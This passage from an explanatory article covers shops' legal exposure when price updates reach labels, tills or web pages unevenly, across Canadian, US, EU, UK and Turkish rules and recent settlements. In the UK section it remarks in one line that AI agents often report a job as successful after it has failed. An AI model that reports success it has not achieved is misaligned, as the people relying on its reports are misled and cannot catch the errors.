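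Competition Bureau Canada's *Double ticketing* explains that "supply" includes an offer to sell, so the shop may commit the offence before anyone pays. The rule doesn't apply once the seller has removed or obscured the old price. So the order of writes matters even for stickers. If staff put a $240 sticker next to the $200 one and plan to peel off the old one later, they have created the two prices that the section prohibits.

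Section 54 does not mention honest mistakes, but Canadian courts generally allow a defendant to answer regulatory offences of this kind by proving due diligence, meaning that it took all reasonable care. A shop with good price checks could argue this. In Quebec, the buyer also has a direct right. The province's consumer office, the Office de la protection du consommateur, states in *Double labelling* that a merchant must sell at the lowest advertised price.

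### Michigan's bonus

The United States has no nationwide rule that a shop must honour its shelf price, as Kiplinger's *Overcharged at Checkout* explains, but states have their own laws. California generally requires shops to charge the lowest price they have posted, quoted or advertised and for which the shopper qualifies. A price given by a chatbot could count as "quoted". In Massachusetts, shoppers get some wrongly scanned groceries free or at a discount.

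Michigan's law, the Michigan Legislature's *Shopping Reform and Modernization Act* (2011), gives shoppers a reason to report errors. A shopper with a receipt has 30 days to tell the seller about an overcharge, and the seller then has two days to refund the difference and pay a bonus:

bonus = 10 × overcharge, but at least $1 and at most $5.

| Overcharge | Ten times the overcharge | Bonus | Refund plus bonus |
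|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| $0.30 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.30 |
| $2.00 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| $40.00 | $400.00 | $5.00 | $45.00 |

The seller can decline to pay the bonus, but according to the State of Michigan, a buyer who doesn't receive both payments can sue for actual damages or $250, whichever is greater, plus up to $300 in legal fees. Refusing to pay $45 for the coffee machine could therefore cost the shop $550.

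The bonus works well for groceries, where a five-cent error costs the shop 21 times what it gained, but it does little to discourage large overcharges. If a shop sells 30 coffee machines at $240 under a $200 label, it takes an extra $1,200. It would lose money on the error only if at least 27 of the 30 buyers noticed and complained. The heading of the bonus section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Michigan § 445.319* (2011), excludes sellers who overcharge intentionally, so they presumably face the act's other penalties.

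Michigan retailers must also charge the lowest displayed price when displayed prices conflict, according to the State of Michigan's *Item pricing and scanning accuracy questions and answers*.

### The 98% standard

NIST Handbook 130, a collection of model rules that inspectors in many states follow, includes a procedure that fails a shop when more than 2% of the checked prices are wrong. A partial update can quickly bring a shop to that limit.

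Suppose a shop raises every price overnight, and the labels and the tills each miss 1% of the changes independently. A label and till disagree when exactly one of them has changed, which happens for

2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, or 1.98%, of products.

The shop's overall accuracy is 98.02%, just above the standard. But an inspector who checks a sample of 100 products has about a 32% chance of finding three or more errors, which would fail the shop. In about half of the mismatches, the tills have the new price and the labels don't, so the customer pays too much.

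A shop that passes a pricing inspection is still liable for its remaining errors. A Michigan shopper who paid $240 for an item labeled $200 can claim her $45 even if the shop scored 99%.

### Recent cases over till prices

American authorities have brought several large cases over till overcharges this autumn. None of the announcements mentions an AI agent.

The largest settlement is with the discount chain Family Dollar, which agreed to pay $63 million over allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states. The settlement consists of a $40 million fund for customers, a $20 million discount programme and about $3 million for the states. Durbin (2026), in *Family Dollar to pay $63 million to settle allegations*, reports that a judge still has to approve the settlement.

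One allegation closely resembles a partial update. In January 2025, customers in at least seven states reported that Family Dollar wouldn't honour a "2 for $20" offer on nappies, although the offer appeared in its app and on shelf tags. A customer in Michigan photographed the tag and showed the picture at the till. The manager told her the price was wrong and removed the tag. The manager may well have been right that head office had never meant the offer to apply there, but the store had still shown it to the customer.

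According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $63 Million National Settlement with Family Dollar Stores* (2026), the authorities allege that Family Dollar failed to fix differences between shown and charged prices despite thousands of failed inspections and hundreds of complaints. The proposed order would require a pricing-accuracy programme with an independent assessment and annual certification.

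The FTC (2026) and 20 states sued Dollar General, a rival chain, on 26 October over similar conduct, and the case is ongoing. Dollar General had already paid Pennsylvania $1.55 million. Its stores there failed more than 40% of price inspections between 2019 and 2023, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Dave Sunday Obtains $1.55 Million Settlement with Dollar General*. The company reasonably argues that a perfect match is "virtually impossible", but stores can have some mismatches without failing that many inspections.

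On 4 December, the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $6.3 million to settle claims of price overcharges in California. Medina (2026), in *CVS to Pay $6 Million in Consumer Settlement to Resolve Price Overcharges*, reports that 24 of 81 CVS stores in San Diego County had violations. For five years, the company must audit its stores and run a price-accuracy programme with a price-tracking database. This settlement and Family Dollar's each come to a little under $8,000 per store.

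Smaller numbers of errors can also be expensive. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Issues Notice of Intended Action to Five Below* (2025) lists 30 alleged pricing violations at nearly 20 of the chain's stores. Without admitting wrongdoing, Five Below later agreed to pay $179,500, or about $6,000 per alleged violation, compared with the $5 bonus.

### Misleading prices in the European Union

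European law has no general equivalent of Australia's lower-price rule, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading practices. A practice is misleading if it gives false information, such as a wrong price, that is likely to lead the average consumer to make a *transactional decision* she wouldn't otherwise have made.

That decision can be to enter a shop, not only to buy something. The EU's Court of Justice held this in Trento Sviluppo (2013), a case about a discounted laptop that shoppers couldn't find in the store. So if the coffee machine's web page shows $200 and the store charges $240, the store may have misled a customer who made the trip, even if she learned the real price at the till and left without buying.

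A trader can also be liable for a single wrong answer. In UPC Magyarország (2015), a cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period his bill covered, and as a result he paid two providers for the same days. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the error was accidental, only one person was misinformed, and he could have found the correct date himself. A trader whose chatbot quotes one customer a price from an old table is in much the same position.

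A practice can also be misleading even if the trader took care. In CHS Tour Services (2013), a travel agency advertised exclusive access to certain hotels. The hotels had promised this in their contracts but then let rooms to a competitor. The court held that the brochure could be misleading even if the agency had been as careful as anyone could expect. By the same reasoning, a shop couldn't rely on its till supplier's confirmation that the new price was live as a defence.

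Taking care can still reduce a trader's penalty. Each member state sets its own fines, and authorities are supposed to consider how serious the breach was, whether the trader had broken the rules before and what the trader did to repair the harm. For widespread breaches that several countries pursue together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries.

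### Misleading prices in the United Kingdom

The UK's version of these rules is in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the relevant part of which took effect on 6 April 2025. According to Business Companion's *Guidance for Traders on Pricing Practices* (2026), that part also applies to foreign sellers because UK law covers any website that offers products to UK consumers.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority can now fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. As in the EU, a false price can be misleading even if it was an honest error. Many misleading practices are also crimes in the UK, but due diligence is a defence to a criminal charge. The business must show that the cause was a mistake, someone else's act, bad information from another person or an accident beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions.

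With the coffee machine, the timeout at the tills might count as an accident, but it would be harder to show that the shop took enough precautions. A shop that changes labels before tills, checks the agent's list against a register and compares the systems afterwards has a decent argument that it did. If it relied only on the agent's message that the job was complete, I doubt it would persuade a court, because agents often report success after a failure.

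### Cancelling orders as price errors

A seller that notices the error after a customer orders may want to cancel the order and refund the customer. Whether a regulator accepts this depends on the country and industry.

On 20 November 2026, Turkey's trade ministry announced that its advertising board had fined a company 1,083,706 lira for cancelling online orders because of a "price error". The orders were for Nutella and liquid detergent, according to the Turkish news agency DHA (*‘Fiyat hatası’ gerekçesiyle iptal edilen siparişe 1 milyon TL ceza*). The board found that the advertisements violated the duty to give consumers correct prices and to be transparent, and ordered the company to stop them.

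The company had also said that it delivered the goods, which didn't match the documents the consumer supplied. This must have hurt its credibility, so the decision doesn't establish that every cancellation over a wrong price is illegal in Turkey. The announcement also leaves out the advertised prices, so readers can't tell whether the error was obvious. It does show that a company can't end an investigation just by calling something a price error.

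The US Department of Transportation is more forgiving about air fares. Its regulations forbid an airline to raise the price of a ticket after the customer has paid, and the department used to apply this to mistaken fares too. In May 2015, its enforcement office announced that it would stop doing so if the airline met these conditions:

- It proves that the fare was a mistake.
- It refunds the ticket.
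- It reimburses the buyer's reasonable and documented expenses that depended on the ticket, such as a hotel booking that can't be cancelled.

The office intended this policy to last until the department made a final rule on mistaken fares. No such rule seems to have followed, so the 2015 policy appears to stand. But the policy is only a decision about enforcement, so the ban on raising prices after purchase remains in force and the department could go back to applying it.

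This policy doesn't cover shops, but it is a sensible model for them. Suppose a customer orders the coffee machine at the mistaken price of $24 and buys $15 worth of capsules that fit no other machine. Cancelling on the airline terms would cost the shop $15 on top of the refund, while honouring the order would cost it $126. If the shop cancelled, the customer would lose the bargain but no money. German contract law reaches a similar result when it makes a seller pay for the buyer's wasted expenses.

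### Records that can settle a dispute

Most of these rules make little distinction between a wrong price set by an agent, a scheduled job or an employee. The shop has to establish what the buyer saw, what she paid and when. An agent's log is poor evidence of this because it records the prices the agent sent. It won't show that a cached page kept the old price for an hour or that nobody replaced the label.

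Buyers, meanwhile, may have good evidence. Kiplinger advises shoppers to photograph the shelf tag, and the Michigan customer at Family Dollar did exactly that. Take the earlier example of a customer who picks up the coffee machine just before a price rise:

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9:55 | The customer photographs the $200 label | Her photograph |
| 9:58 | Staff change the label to $240 | The shop's label record, if it has one |
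| 10:00 | The tills change to $240 | The till log |
| 10:05 | The customer pays $240 | Her receipt |

With only the photograph and the receipt, an inspector would see a $40 overcharge. The label record shows that the label and the till matched when the customer paid. In Canada this should be a complete answer to a double-ticketing charge, because section 54 compares prices at the time of supply. Without the 9:58 entry, the shop can't prove that the prices matched. The clocks also have to agree. If the tills run three minutes fast, a sale logged at 10:00 happened at 9:57, when the label still showed $200.

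A shop can collect most of this automatically. For every sale, it can store the charged price together with the shown price and its version number. Staff can scan each new label as they put it up. The program that reads prices as a buyer sees them can save a dated copy of each page, and the chatbot's transcripts should include the price it gave and the time. The shop should keep all of this with the record of the approved price, which it already needs to prove a mistake.

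A court judgment described in the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Secures Consent Judgment Against Family Dollar* requires Family Dollar to submit records to the state showing that it follows its own pricing procedures. The chain must also post a notice at each of its Arizona tills saying that it will honour the lower price.

The same records can be used against a shop that ignores them. If the comparison program reported on Monday that the tills were charging $40 too much, and the shop was still overcharging on Tuesday, it would have trouble claiming that the error was accidental or that it had taken all reasonable precautions. A prosecutor could argue that the overcharging had become intentional.

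A shop that acts on the report can find everyone who paid more than the shown price in its sales records. If 12 people bought the coffee machine at $240 under the $200 label, refunding the difference costs $480, and the shop can do it the same day for anyone who paid by card or left an email address. Family Dollar has to advertise its $40 million fund in its stores and on its app, and wait for customers to come forward.
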